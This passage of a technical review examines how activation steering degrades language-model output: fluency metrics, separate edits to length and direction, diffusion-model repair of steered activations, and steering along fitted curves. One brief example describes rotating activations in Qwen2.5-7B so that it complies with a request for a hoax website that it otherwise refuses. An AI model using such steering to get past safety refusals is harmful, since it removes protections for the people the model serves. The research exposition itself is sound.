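The strength at which quality began to fall depended on the attribute. In Llama 8B, similarity to reference summaries stayed stable between −1.5 and 1.5 for sentiment, but dropped sharply above 1 for toxicity. Toxic text barely appeared until the strength reached 2, and then it was mostly loops of toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Larger models kept their output quality at strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones, perhaps because their extra layers can compensate for the edit.

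The summarization study suggests that strong steering damages summaries by pushing activations out of distribution, but it didn't measure how far the activations were from natural ones. In the usual account, later layers can't process such activations and should produce broken sentences. The first stage of damage doesn't seem to fit that account, because the summaries were readable but wrong, which a fluency score alone would miss.

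### Fluency scores that broken text can pass

Many steering studies check quality with the perplexity of the generated text, measured by a separate model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. It compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning across 60 concepts on four models, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. A judge model scored fluency from 0 to 2. On 1,200 outputs, its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.62.

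Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero. A steered model that kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" had low perplexity because its text was predictable, while fine-tuned models wrote fluent, ornate sentences with high perplexity. The share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. This measure works for failures that consist of repetition, but a random string of different words would also score high.

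The zero correlation pools three very different ways of controlling a model, so perplexity may still track quality within one method as its strength rises. But the result weakens comparisons like the one by Vogels and colleagues, who used low perplexity as the evidence that steering up to a Mahalanobis cut-off preserved text quality. The result doesn't apply to the perplexity ratio, which doesn't use generated text.

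### Strength changes everything at once

A larger α both moves the activation further and makes the text worse, so the distance moved and the loss of quality correlate whether or not one causes the other.

Suppose we collect two answers at each of three steering strengths. At the lowest strength, their activations are 2 and 4 units from natural ones, and both answers score 95 for quality. At the middle strength, the distances are 6 and 8 and both answers score 60. At the highest, the distances are 10 and 12 and both score 10. Across all six answers, distance and quality have a correlation of −0.95. But the two answers at each strength score the same despite their different distances, so distance doesn't help predict quality once we know the strength.

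Output quality could instead fall because steering adds too much of the concept. In the proportional stage, each unit of steering strength adds a roughly constant amount to the concept's log-odds. Suppose each unit adds 1 to the log-odds of the word "carrot" at every step, and the word starts at a probability of 1 percent. Its probability is 3 percent at α = 1, 7 percent at α = 2, 17 percent at α = 3 and 60 percent at α = 5. A model that picks "carrot" for more than half of its words writes nonsense, even if every later layer processes its input normally. This also explains why steadily increasing the strength can leave the text intact for a while and then ruin it quickly.

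The carrot sentences, the loops of toxic words and the invented good news fit this explanation. The answers from Qwen3.5-27B fit it less well, since repeated tags and formatting markers aren't an excess of harmfulness. However, that vector came from a model trained on code, so it may have carried formatting habits along with the harmful behaviour.

In the summarisation study, Braun and colleagues skipped steering at any token whose activation already lay past the average positive example along the steering direction. This improved quality but weakened control of the text, so either the smaller shift in activations or the weaker expression of the concept could explain the improvement.

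In the second, they combined steering with a prompt asking for the same property. On Gemma 12B, the combination reached a sentiment score of about 0.5 in either direction at a strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. Prompting can therefore supply much of the concept effect without stronger steering. When they did the same for topic on one of the Qwen models, the summaries were less similar to the references than with steering alone at the same strength, especially beyond a strength of 1. Quality was therefore lower when more of the concept was present, even with the same vector at the same strength. This favours the explanation that too much of the concept lowers quality, but not decisively. A summary that sticks to one topic may match a general reference poorly without being badly written, and the extra prompt also changes the activations.

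### Rival predictors of failure

Some predictors don't use the steered activations. In his master's thesis, Braun asked why steering works on some behaviours and not on others. Using Llama 2-7B-Chat, he built vectors for 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, then tested them on held-out questions.

One predictor of how well steering worked was the agreement among the difference vectors, which he measured by taking the cosine between each training pair's difference and the average difference v. Where the pairs agreed, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions. For example, if a pair's difference is v plus a deviation at right angles to it, and v has length 8 and the deviation has length 6, the cosine is 0.8. If the deviation has length 24, the cosine is 0.32, and v is a poor description of any single pair.

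The other predictor was d′, the measure of class separability described earlier. It still predicted steering success when he replaced v with directions from two standard classifiers.

Either predictor can be high while the other is low. If every pair differs by exactly v, which has length 8, but the prompts vary along v with a standard deviation of 8, agreement is perfect and d′ is only 1. If the differences instead vary widely at right angles to v while both groups stay tightly clustered along it, d′ is high and agreement is low.

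Neither predictor can explain why text quality collapses as α rises, because both are fixed once the training pairs are chosen. They have the same value at α = 1, where the text is fine, and at α = 5, where it is broken. Braun also measured success on questions with two possible answers, which leave little room for text to become incoherent. The predictors could still help identify which vectors cause damage. A vector whose pairs disagree probably needs a higher strength to reach a given concept effect, and so may damage the text more. A dose study could test this by scoring text generated with high-agreement and low-agreement vectors.

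Macocco and colleagues found that the type of model also strongly predicted the effect of steering. In instruction-tuned models, steering barely introduced the target concept and left the writing about as fluent as it was without steering. In base models, steering that introduced the concept also reduced fluency.

### What a fair test needs

To show that distance from natural activations predicts bad text, a study has to separate distance from steering strength and from the concept effect. The simplest way to hold strength fixed is to use one vector at one value of α on many prompts. Mahalanobis distance still varies across prompts, because the same shift takes some activations further from the natural mean than others. The Fréchet and earth mover's distances don't vary when the vector and α are fixed, so they can't be used for this test.

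The steering strength should leave some answers coherent and others incoherent. In the Qwen3.5-27B experiment, α = 3 produced 63 coherent answers and 250 incoherent ones with the same vectors and settings. If distance from the natural distribution causes the damage, the activations behind the incoherent answers should lie further from it than those behind the coherent ones.

The concept effect is harder to hold fixed because scores on broken text are misleading. A judge may count "carrot" repeated fifty times as strong concept expression, while a string of formatting markers scores zero for harmfulness. The preference score of Xu and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses prepared answers, so it can be measured even when the model's own answer would be garbled. Researchers could compare coherent and incoherent answers with similar preference scores.

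Each output needs its own measurement of how far the activations are from their natural distribution. Measuring at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, keeps the output from affecting this distance. Once a steered model has written a few garbled words, those words produce unusual activations of their own, so a distance measured late in an answer may be a result of the garbled text.

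Finally, the prediction has to work on prompts that were not used to fit it, and preferably on new concepts. It should also be more accurate than simpler predictions based on steering strength, the preference score and the unsteered model's quality on the same prompt.

None of the dose studies described here meets all these conditions. Xu and colleagues come closest on unseen prompts, but they predict from strength and don't measure distance. Vogels and colleagues compute a distance for every token but use it to choose the strength, so distance and strength can't be separated. Cao and colleagues have the right mixture of good and bad answers at one strength but report no distances for them.

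Even a study that met every condition would show only that distance predicts damage, because prompts that start further out may also be harder for the model in other ways. To test whether distance causes the damage, researchers would have to change the distance directly while keeping the concept the same. They could do this by altering length and direction separately or by moving steered activations back toward natural ones.

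## Controlled experiments: changing length and direction separately

Adding a steering vector changes an activation's length and direction together, so a dose study can't show which change ruins the text. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two with edits that hold one fixed while the other varies. Their results count against abnormal length as the cause, because restoring the original length after strong steering made little difference in one comparison and made the model's predictions much worse in another.

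### The set-up

The experiments cover four Llama models, two Qwen models and one Gemma model, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In each, Aparin and Gaintseva edited the residual stream at every token, at a single layer three quarters of the way through the model.

The concepts came from four datasets. For truthfulness (TruthfulQA), the task metric was accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB), it was the share of 128-token continuations that were positive, and for toxicity (CivilComments), the share that a classifier rated non-toxic. Within each comparison, every edit used the same steering vector v.

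They measured damage as worse prediction of Wikipedia passages, using the perplexity ratio, and as fewer correct answers on MMLU, not as garbled text.

### Where the concept is stored

Aparin and Gaintseva first tested whether an activation's length carries any information about the concept. They trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to tell positive examples from negative ones, using the raw activation, the activation scaled to length 1, or the length alone. For sentiment on SST-2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the accuracies were 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 percent respectively. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and accuracy from length alone was close to chance. This was true even in Gemma, where natural lengths vary most.

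The probe results support steering methods that target a direction and ignore length when setting how much of the concept to add. Length could still affect how the later layers process the token, even if it carries no information about sentiment.

### Six ways to steer to the same concept score

The six edits differ in whether they restore the activation's original length r, and in whether every token ends at the same concept score.

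- Plain addition uses one strength α for all tokens. A search sets α so that the average concept score after steering hits a target.
- Rescaled addition does the same, then shrinks or stretches each activation back to length r.
- Matched addition picks a separate α for each token so that every token ends exactly at the target score γ. It leaves the new length alone.
- Rotation to a target puts every token at score γ and keeps its length: y = r(γv + √(1 − γ²)·u), where u is the direction of the part of x perpendicular to v. This is the same as matched addition followed by rescaling.
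- Rotation by a fixed angle turns every token toward v by the same number of degrees and keeps its length.
- Rotation with a length factor multiplies the result of rotation to a target by a number β.

Suppose three tokens all start with a concept score of 0.05. One has an ordinary length of 100, one is short at 60, and one is a very long first token, like those in Llama and Qwen models, at 1,000. The settings are α = 93, a fixed angle of 41.6 degrees and a target score of 0.7, chosen so that every edit takes the ordinary token to a score of 0.7. Each cell gives the token's final concept score and length.

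| Edit | Ordinary token | Short token | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.70, length 140 | 0.85, length 113 | 0.14, length 1,009 |
| Rescaled addition | 0.70, length 100 | 0.85, length 60 | 0.14, length 1,000 |
| Matched addition | 0.70, length 140 | 0.70, length 84 | 0.70, length 1,399 |
| Rotation to a target | 0.70, length 100 | 0.70, length 60 | 0.70, length 1,000 |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | 0.70, length 100 | 0.70, length 60 | 0.70, length 1,000 |
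| Rotation with β = 1.2 | 0.70, length 120 | 0.70, length 72 | 0.70, length 1,200 |

The two kinds of norm-preserving rotation give the same result here only because the tokens start with the same score. A token that started at −0.2 would end at 0.50 after the fixed-angle rotation.

### Restoring the length after steering

Plain and rescaled addition give each token's activation the same direction and differ only in the length they give it. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the two methods had similar task metrics and perplexity at every target score. If abnormal length were the main cause of the damage, rescaling should have prevented much of it.

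Matched addition and rotation to a target also produce activations that differ only in length. The two methods performed about the same at low target scores. At high target scores, rotation raised perplexity far more and lowered MMLU accuracy more, even though only rotation kept every activation at its natural length. On the task metrics, the two were comparable on average, with more variation between models and datasets.

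Varying the length factor β tests the same thing in small steps, since β changes the length but not the direction. The table gives the average perplexity ratio for each β and, for two of them, the change in the task metric in percentage points.

| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
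| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a target of 0.7, lengthening activations by 20 percent reduces the perplexity ratio by a factor of about 1.8. The task metric differs by at most 2.5 points across the four values of β, and Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that length controls stability and direction controls the concept. But a difference of 2.5 points is not negligible compared with the total task gain at that target, which is between 2.3 and 4.8 points.

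The model also remains badly degraded after a 1.8-fold improvement. A perplexity ratio of 151.8 means that the model gives the actual next token, on a geometric average, about 1/152 of its usual probability. Lengthening the activations to β = 1.2 raises this to about 1/84, which reduces the increase in log perplexity by roughly 12 percent. Direction matters much more, since moving the target from 0.5 to 0.7 at constant length multiplies the ratio by 19. There is also little practical reason to steer as far as 0.7, because the task gain there is smaller than at 0.3, where the perplexity ratio is only 1.71.

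The first row is the most direct evidence on the effect of abnormal length, because a target of 0.1 barely turns the activations. In that row, the perplexity ratio stayed between 1.10 and 1.12 whether the activations were shortened by 10 percent or lengthened by 20 percent. In most of these models, length naturally varies by about this much between generated tokens. It is still unknown whether a model would work well with activations of twice the usual length in a nearly natural direction.

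The 70-billion-parameter model was more fragile than average at high targets. Its perplexity ratio was 19.2 at a target of 0.5 and 453.1 at 0.7, and setting β = 1.2 reduced these to 11.2 and 281.6. In Braun and colleagues' summarisation study, by contrast, larger models tolerated strengths that ruined smaller ones. But they measured strength in different units, multiples of the mean difference, and a given multiple may rotate a large model's activations less. Aparin and Gaintseva also tested only one model of this size.

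Length and concept score together don't determine the damage. The earlier experiment that rotated only the part of the activation perpendicular to v kept both fixed, but perplexity rose and MMLU accuracy fell by a little over one point.

### Two comparisons that disagree

Both pairs of edits isolate length, yet they give different answers. Rescaling is harmless after plain addition and very harmful after matched addition.

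Plain addition leaves tokens with uneven final scores, so it lengthens activations more than if every token ended at the average score, and rescaling has more to undo. This follows from the formula for the norm ratio, at least for tokens that start nearly perpendicular to v. A token's lengthening depends only on its starting and final scores, and it grows faster and faster as the final score rises. If every token ends at 0.7, each becomes 1.40 times as long. If half end at 0.5 and half at 0.9, the average score is still 0.7, but tokens become 1.72 times as long on average.

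In their appendices, Aparin and Gaintseva show that matched addition and rotation to a target put almost every token exactly on the target score, while the three fixed-strength edits (plain addition, rescaled addition and rotation by a fixed angle) scatter tokens widely around it. They use this scatter to explain why rotation by a fixed angle has a much higher perplexity than rescaled addition at high targets, even though both preserve length and reach the same average score. They conclude that which tokens turn, and how far, matters more than whether length stays the same. They don't test why length matters in one pair of edits and not in the other.

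The first token may be the reason. In Llama and Qwen models it acts as an attention sink, a position that gets much of the attention heads' weight when no other token is more useful. In the worked example, plain and rescaled addition barely change this token, with a score of 0.14, because its activation is so long. The other four edits turn it to 0.7. If a turned first token no longer works as a sink, attention heads would bring unusual content into all the other tokens, and that content would change longer activations less. Length would then matter after matched addition, where the sink is broken, and hardly matter after plain addition, where it still works. The β results partly fit this explanation, since length had little effect wherever the damage was mild.

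This is a conjecture, and it assumes that the edit also covered the first token of each Wikipedia passage. Rerunning matched addition and rotation without editing the first token would test it. If the conjecture is right, the gap between the two methods should shrink, and it should also be smaller in Gemma, whose first token doesn't stand out in the same way.

### Why longer activations might help

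Aparin and Gaintseva's capacity hypothesis is that an activation's length limits how much information it can hold. If so, strong steering at a fixed length would use much of that capacity for the concept and displace other information the model needs to write fluently. A somewhat longer activation would have room for both.

Taken literally, this conflicts with layer normalisation. At a target of 0.7, the part of the activation perpendicular to v makes up 71 percent of its length for any β. The next layer normalises its input, so the normalised input is the same at β = 1.2 as at β = 1.

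What β does change is the weight of everything that later layers add. Each layer computes

x ← x + f(norm(x))

Divide the whole equation by β and write z for x/β. Since norm(z) equals norm(x), this gives

z ← z + (1/β)·f(norm(z))

These models normalise the final activation again before converting it into probabilities, so its overall scale doesn't affect the output. Lengthening the steered activations by 20 percent therefore gives exactly the same predictions as keeping their length and scaling the output of every later layer to 83 percent. Matched addition with a target of 0.7 effectively scales the later layers' outputs to about 71 percent, while rotation to the same target leaves them at full strength.

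Unsteered transformers show the same effect as their residual streams grow. Figliolia and Millidge estimate its strength in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) and redesign the stream to remove it. If L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the stream's expected squared length is L, so the next layer has to write a vector of length about √L to overwrite it. That length is 7.7 after 60 layers, and steering with β = 1.2 raises it to 9.3.

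Under strong steering, weaker later layers seem to help, for at least two possible reasons. The later layers may respond to an unusual direction by writing something harmful, so less of it is better. Or their output may be normal in size and content but too large relative to the activation's original content, which has shrunk to 71 percent of its usual length. Matched addition keeps that content at full length and so preserves the usual balance. The second explanation is close to the capacity hypothesis, except that the limit comes from competition with later layers, not from the length itself. Comparing what the later layers write with and without steering would help distinguish the two explanations.

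*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* assumes that an activation's length hardly affects what the model computes. This assumption fits the results at low target scores but not at 0.7.

### Limits of the experiments

Aparin and Gaintseva steered at one layer per model and note that the best combination of angle and length may differ at other layers. The equivalence above gives a reason to expect this, because a length factor applied at 75 percent depth weakens only the last quarter of the layers, while the same factor applied halfway through would weaken half of them, including many that contribute more.

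The experiments used a single random seed and two folds (different splits of the data). The number of runs isn't entirely clear, because seven models, four datasets and two folds make 56 combinations, but the counts of which β did best add up to 70 for each target. At a target of 0.7, β = 1.2 had the lowest perplexity in all 70, so there is little doubt about the direction of the result.

The best value of β is unknown because perplexity at the two highest targets was still falling at β = 1.2, the largest value tested. Matched addition corresponds to a β of about 1.40 at a target of 0.7.

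### The case for preserving length

Several steering methods are designed to preserve length. An early one, *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024), builds on the Householder transformation, which reflects a vector across a hyperplane. For any two vectors of the same length, some reflection maps one to the other. Storing a reflection matrix for every activation would take too much memory, so the method uses one shared boundary per layer, reflects activations on its negative side across it, and then adjusts their angle.

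Vu and Nguyen make the most developed argument for rotation. Unlike an additive strength, an angle means the same thing at every layer. Rotation can also turn an activation past v, which addition can't do. They illustrate this with a request for a hoax website. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses at 20 degrees, complies at 200, and at 300 declines but offers to build a website about misinformation.

Vu and Nguyen also edit the activation in a different place from Aparin and Gaintseva. Their rotation acts after each normalisation step, on the input to the attention and feed-forward weights. Extra length there would directly affect the computation, so keeping the length constant is a sensible precaution. Aparin and Gaintseva edit before normalisation, which removes any difference in length before the next layer's weights are applied. Vu and Nguyen's reasoning therefore implies that rescaling after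 plain addition should change little, which is what happened. It gives no reason to expect that restoring the length of the residual stream will improve the text.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* restores each activation's length for a different reason. It reports that activations at a given layer have nearly the same length across inputs, so it models them as points on a sphere. A longer activation would therefore be unusual, but not necessarily harmful. Lengths also vary much more in Gemma than in the Llama and Qwen models.

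The experimental evidence for preserving length is weaker than the number of methods that do this suggests. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) finds that a length-preserving rotation beats a matched additive edit, but the comparison uses the paper's own safety metric, which doesn't measure fluency. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) attribute a large improvement over an earlier rotation method to preserving length, but both formulas they compare preserve it, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

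The largest reported gain in fluency comes from Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. They steer with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, and use three guards to keep the text fluent. The first rescales each steered activation to its original length, the second limits the activation's projection onto v to between 0 and 40, and the third is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. On part of a toxicity-reduction task with Gemma-2-2B, using all three cut the perplexity of the generated text from about 82 to 30 and reduced repetition about threefold.

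Repetitive text can have low perplexity, but here repetition fell along with perplexity, so the improvement is probably real. However, Eshraghi and colleagues switched the guards on and off only as a group, so we can't tell from this result what restoring the length contributed.

The other two guards could plausibly explain much of the gain. A repetition penalty reduces repetition directly, whatever the activations look like. Limiting the projection weakens steering on any token that would otherwise pass the upper limit, and this weaker steering may be why the text improved. Eshraghi and colleagues write that steering was identical with and without the guards, which seems inconsistent with a guard that caps it. They also describe applying the cap after the rescaling, so tokens that reach the cap don't end up at their original length. Testing all eight on/off combinations of the three guards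 would show how much of the gain depends on length.

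## Repair experiments: moving steered activations back toward natural ones

Restoring a steered activation's length leaves its direction as unusual as before. A full repair would move the whole activation back to where natural ones lie and keep the concept that steering added. If steering degrades text because it pushes activations outside the natural distribution, repaired activations should produce better text than unrepaired ones at the same level of concept expression. Some researchers correct each activation after steering, while others steer along a curve fitted to natural activations, which should make correction unnecessary.

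### A diffusion model of activations

To correct activations, Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, on activations instead of pictures. They call it a Generative Latent Prior. Training mixes a natural activation z₀ with random noise ε, in proportions set by a number t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

The network receives the mixture and t, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the step from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, the sampler starts from pure noise (t = 1) and takes small steps against the predicted direction until t = 0. The network has to learn which activations are common, but the researcher doesn't have to assume they are Gaussian or lie near a surface.

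Luo and colleagues trained their diffusion models on one billion activations that Llama models produced on web pages, taken from a middle layer (layer 7 of the 1B model and layer 15 of the 8B model). They left out the marker at the start of each document because its activation vector is very long. Their largest diffusion model for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as Llama 1B itself.

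A check on 50,000 activations used the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariances. Two sets of real activations differ slightly by this measure, and the distance between them serves as a floor. For Llama 1B, the distance between generated and real activations was 0.53, against a floor of 0.22. For Llama 8B, it was 5.93, against a floor of 2.60. Sparse autoencoder outputs were farther from real activations, at 1.99 for Llama 1B and 6.91 for Llama 8B, even though the autoencoders only had to reconstruct real activations.

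Both diffusion models have Fréchet distances a little over twice the floor, so they are imperfect. The Fréchet distance is also a weak test of what they learned, because a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training data would score close to the floor and beat both models without capturing any clusters or curves.

Repair slightly damages even natural, unsteered activations. Luo and colleagues put such activations through the same noising and denoising that they use for repair, then ran the rest of Llama 8B on the result. The model's loss on held-out web text rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. On the chat version of the model, which the diffusion model was not trained on, the loss rose by 0.086. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the increases of 0.051 and 0.086 multiply perplexity by about 1.05 and 1.09.

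### The repair, step by step

The procedure adapts SDEdit, an image-editing method that adds noise to a crude picture and then denoises it into a realistic one with the same layout. For activations it has five steps:

1. Add the steering vector as usual, giving x + αv.
2. Standardise the result by subtracting each coordinate's natural mean and dividing by its natural standard deviation.
3. Mix it half and half with Gaussian noise.
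4. Run the diffusion model from t = 0.5 down to t = 0 in 20 steps.
5. Undo the standardisation and pass the activation to the next layer.

More noise at step 3 gives the diffusion model more freedom to change the activation, and less noise preserves more of the steering.

A simple case shows which parts of a shift survive. Suppose natural activations are Gaussian and the diffusion model has learned them perfectly. Take a principal axis along which standardised activations have mean zero and standard deviation s. Standardising sets the spread of each coordinate to 1, but the principal axes still have unequal spreads because coordinates are correlated. The half-and-half mixture has a standard deviation of ½√(s² + 1) along this axis, and denoising rescales it to s. A position z on the axis therefore becomes

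(z + ε) · s / √(s² + 1)

The table applies this to a steering shift of 3 units along three different axes.

| Natural spread s | Shift before repair, in standard deviations | Share of the shift kept | Shift after repair, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 71% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10% | 3.0 |

Repair keeps nearly all of the shift along a wide axis and removes most of it along a narrow one, where the same shift takes an activation much further from natural activations. It affects the token's original content in the same way, so on the narrow axis, random noise replaces 90 percent of whatever distinguished the token from the average. Real activations are not Gaussian, and if they form tight clusters, the diffusion model can restore an activation more exactly than this formula suggests, because it will often still be clear which cluster the noised activation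 came from.

### Fluency at the same concept strength

Repair weakens the shift, so comparing repaired and unrepaired steering at the same α would be unfair. Luo and colleagues instead compare concept–fluency frontiers. If repair only weakened steering, a repaired model at a high α would behave like an unrepaired one at a lower α, and both would lie on the same frontier. Repair provides a real gain only if the repaired model reaches points above the unrepaired frontier.

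It did so in each setting they tried. In the largest, they steered Llama 8B with 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features, using strengths from 0.2 to 2 times the average activation length, and had a judge model score 2,500 outputs for concept and fluency at each setting. In the second, they steered the chat model toward three personas (evil, sycophantic and prone to inventing facts), with 200 answers for each. The evil vector had the same fluency score, 34 out of 100, at a strength of 3 with repair as at a strength of 2 without it, but the repaired answers were more plainly evil. That score is low, and the sample answers from both versions are hard to follow.

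They also tested positive and negative sentiment on 1,000 sentence openings, using a sentiment classifier and the model's own log-probabilities in place of a judge. Macocco and colleagues found that repetitive text gets higher log-probabilities, and unrepaired steering produced loops such as "I was a very good student" repeated several times. This bias favours the unrepaired model, so the repaired model's advantage on this test is probably real.

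Repair also raised concept and fluency scores more as the diffusion model's loss fell. Luo and colleagues tested this on Llama 1B by training diffusion models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters and using each to repair sentiment steering at strengths of at least one average activation length, where repair helps most. Each 60-fold increase in training computation halves the gap between the loss and its estimated floor, so further gains would take much more computation.

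The usual account predicts this trend, since a better diffusion model should return activations closer to the natural distribution. But a better model also loses less of the token's original content, so the trend may come from smaller models doing more damage to the activations. Running each size on unsteered activations, as in the check on Llama 8B, would show how much of the trend comes from this damage.

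*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) obtains a similar gain without a separate repair model. The layers of its transformer convert their input into a sparse code and keep only the K largest entries, so a later layer can drop unusual components that steering introduced. Under the same frontier protocol, the model's concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, and its fluency fell more slowly as steering strength rose. The two models differ in architecture and training, so part of the gain may come from the parity model storing concepts in a form that is easier to steer.

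### Other explanations for the gain

The frontier result is evidence against the idea that steering degrades text only by adding too much of the concept. If it did, outputs with equal concept scores should be equally fluent, whatever their activations. But concept scores are unreliable on broken text, and a repair that only made the text readable could raise both its concept and fluency scores.

More importantly, Luo and colleagues don't report how far the steered activations were from natural ones, before or after repair. The frontiers show only that the procedure helps, though its design suggests why. Luo and colleagues mention that diffusion loss could measure how unusual activations are, but leave this to future work.

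The diffusion model also processes each token without its context, so it can't correct an activation that is natural but wrong for its sentence, such as the activation for "Thursday" in place of the one for "Monday". Luo and colleagues suggest giving the diffusion model the activation from before steering as an extra input, which would help it keep what steering was not meant to change.

Repair might also work mainly by improving the steering vector. In the Gaussian case, it reduces the shift in the same way for every token, keeping v's components along high-variance directions and shrinking those along low-variance ones. Adding this filtered vector directly would produce the same shift without noise or a diffusion model. To test this on a real model, researchers could average the shift that remains after repair and use it as an ordinary steering vector. If that vector reached the repaired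 frontier, the usual account would still have some support, because the filtered vector avoids directions in which natural activations barely vary. But this result would also mean that additive steering can avoid much of the damage with a better choice of v.

### Measuring the return in a protein model

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, measured naturalness before and after repair in ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, where each token is an amino acid. They trained a diffusion model on 500 million ESM-2 activations. It came about as close to the real distribution as the diffusion model for Llama 1B, at 2.4 times the Fréchet floor.

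They steered toward three chemical properties with mean-difference vectors, then restored each activation's original length so that only its direction changed. They measured naturalness by the diffusion loss, which is higher for activations unlike those in the diffusion model's training data. For hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water), the loss was 0.869 without steering and 1.743 at the highest strength. One repair pass lowered it to 0.944, undoing 91 percent of the rise. Some of this recovery is automatic, because the same diffusion model repaired the activations and scored them. A nearest-neighbour distance or a second, separately trained model would have been a more independent check.

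Repair made the steering more effective, which the Gaussian example doesn't predict. Hinjos and Urcelay compared proteins steered up with proteins steered down. At the highest strength, the difference in their hydrophobicity scores was 1.40 without repair and 3.38 with it. At a fifth of that strength, the difference was 0.11 without repair, which could be chance, and 0.97 with it. This may be because the diffusion model turns an ambiguous activation into one typical of a single amino acid, and a slight push from steering determines which one.

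Even at zero steering strength (α = 0), the repair raised the proteins' hydrophobicity by about 0.8 compared with the same procedure without repair, which is 1.8 standard deviations of the natural variation between proteins. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that pulling activations toward common ones also pushes them in a particular direction. In a language model, a similar drift toward typical web text could raise a fluency score without any steering. The repaired model at α = 0 is therefore the right baseline for a repaired frontier.

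Repair didn't improve the quality of the finished proteins. The procedure masks a tenth of the amino acids, lets the steered model fill them in, and repeats this 30 times. Hinjos and Urcelay scored the results from 0 to 1 by how confidently another program could predict the protein's folded shape. Their six sets of starting proteins averaged between 0.37 and 0.65. After 30 rounds without steering or repair, the averages fell to between 0.23 and 0.32, and strong steering did not noticeably lower them below that. When the finished sequences were run back through ESM-2, the repaired ones also gave activations no more natural than the unrepaired ones.

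Returning activations to the natural distribution showed no benefit here, but the rewriting had already done so much harm that the test had little chance of detecting one, or of detecting any harm from steering. A gentler method that changed only 5 to 50 amino acids kept the folding score between 0.41 and 0.49, but steering had much less effect with that method. A chat model doesn't rewrite its text repeatedly, so it wouldn't have this particular problem.

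### Steering along a fitted curve

The second approach tries to keep activations in the natural region throughout. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks, which cover weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The prompts ask for simple sums, such as which letter comes two after M. The activations for weekdays and months form rings, and those for letters and ages form open curves.

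To steer from Tuesday to Friday, the researchers marked 50 points on a path from the average activation for prompts whose answer is Tuesday to the average for prompts whose answer is Friday. They replaced the last token's activation with each point in turn and recorded the model's next-token probabilities. The straight path runs directly between the two averages, while the curved path follows the fitted ring through Wednesday and Thursday.

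On the curved path, probability moved smoothly from each day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, words unrelated to the task sometimes had more probability than any single day. A ring with seven evenly spaced days shows why. A straight line between neighbouring days stays close to the ring, since its midpoint is 90 percent of the way out from the centre. For days three apart, the midpoint is only 22 percent of the way out.

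Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's natural output probabilities and measured how far each path's outputs were from it. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as their overlap shrinks.

| Task | Number of prompts | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
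| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path deviated about 2.8 times as far on average. The absolute size is harder to interpret, because the main text defines the score as an average over the path, while the appendix describes a sum over its 50 points. If it is a sum, the weekday outputs at a typical point on the straight path overlapped with natural ones by 98 percent, and most of the deviation was near the middle.

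Another difference is that the straight path replaced the whole activation, while the curved path replaced only the top 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the straight path's disadvantage may therefore come from erasing content specific to the prompt. Restricting the straight path to the same 64 components would remove this difference.

It is also unclear how far the experiment applies to strong steering. Both paths stop at the second average, which corresponds to a multiplier of at most 1 in additive steering, and text usually breaks down only at larger multipliers. Continuing past Friday along the ring leads to Saturday, so that path has no equivalent of overshooting. The result shows that a straight shift between two natural points can pass through unnatural ones and produce odd outputs on the way, but not what happens to an activation pushed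 far beyond both points.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight path, the predicted car was blurred or in an ambiguous position, and then it jumped to its destination. Along the curved path, it drove smoothly up the hill. They also gave Llama long random walks over a grid of 25 arbitrary words, from which it learns the grid's layout. Steering along a fitted surface moved the model's predictions along one row or column at a time, while steering in a straight line made them jump.

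### Starting from natural behaviour

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked 20 points along the curve of natural output probabilities and searched for activations that would make the model produce them, starting from the straight line between two averages. If natural behaviour requires natural activations, the search should end near the activation curve, even though its target does not include that curve.

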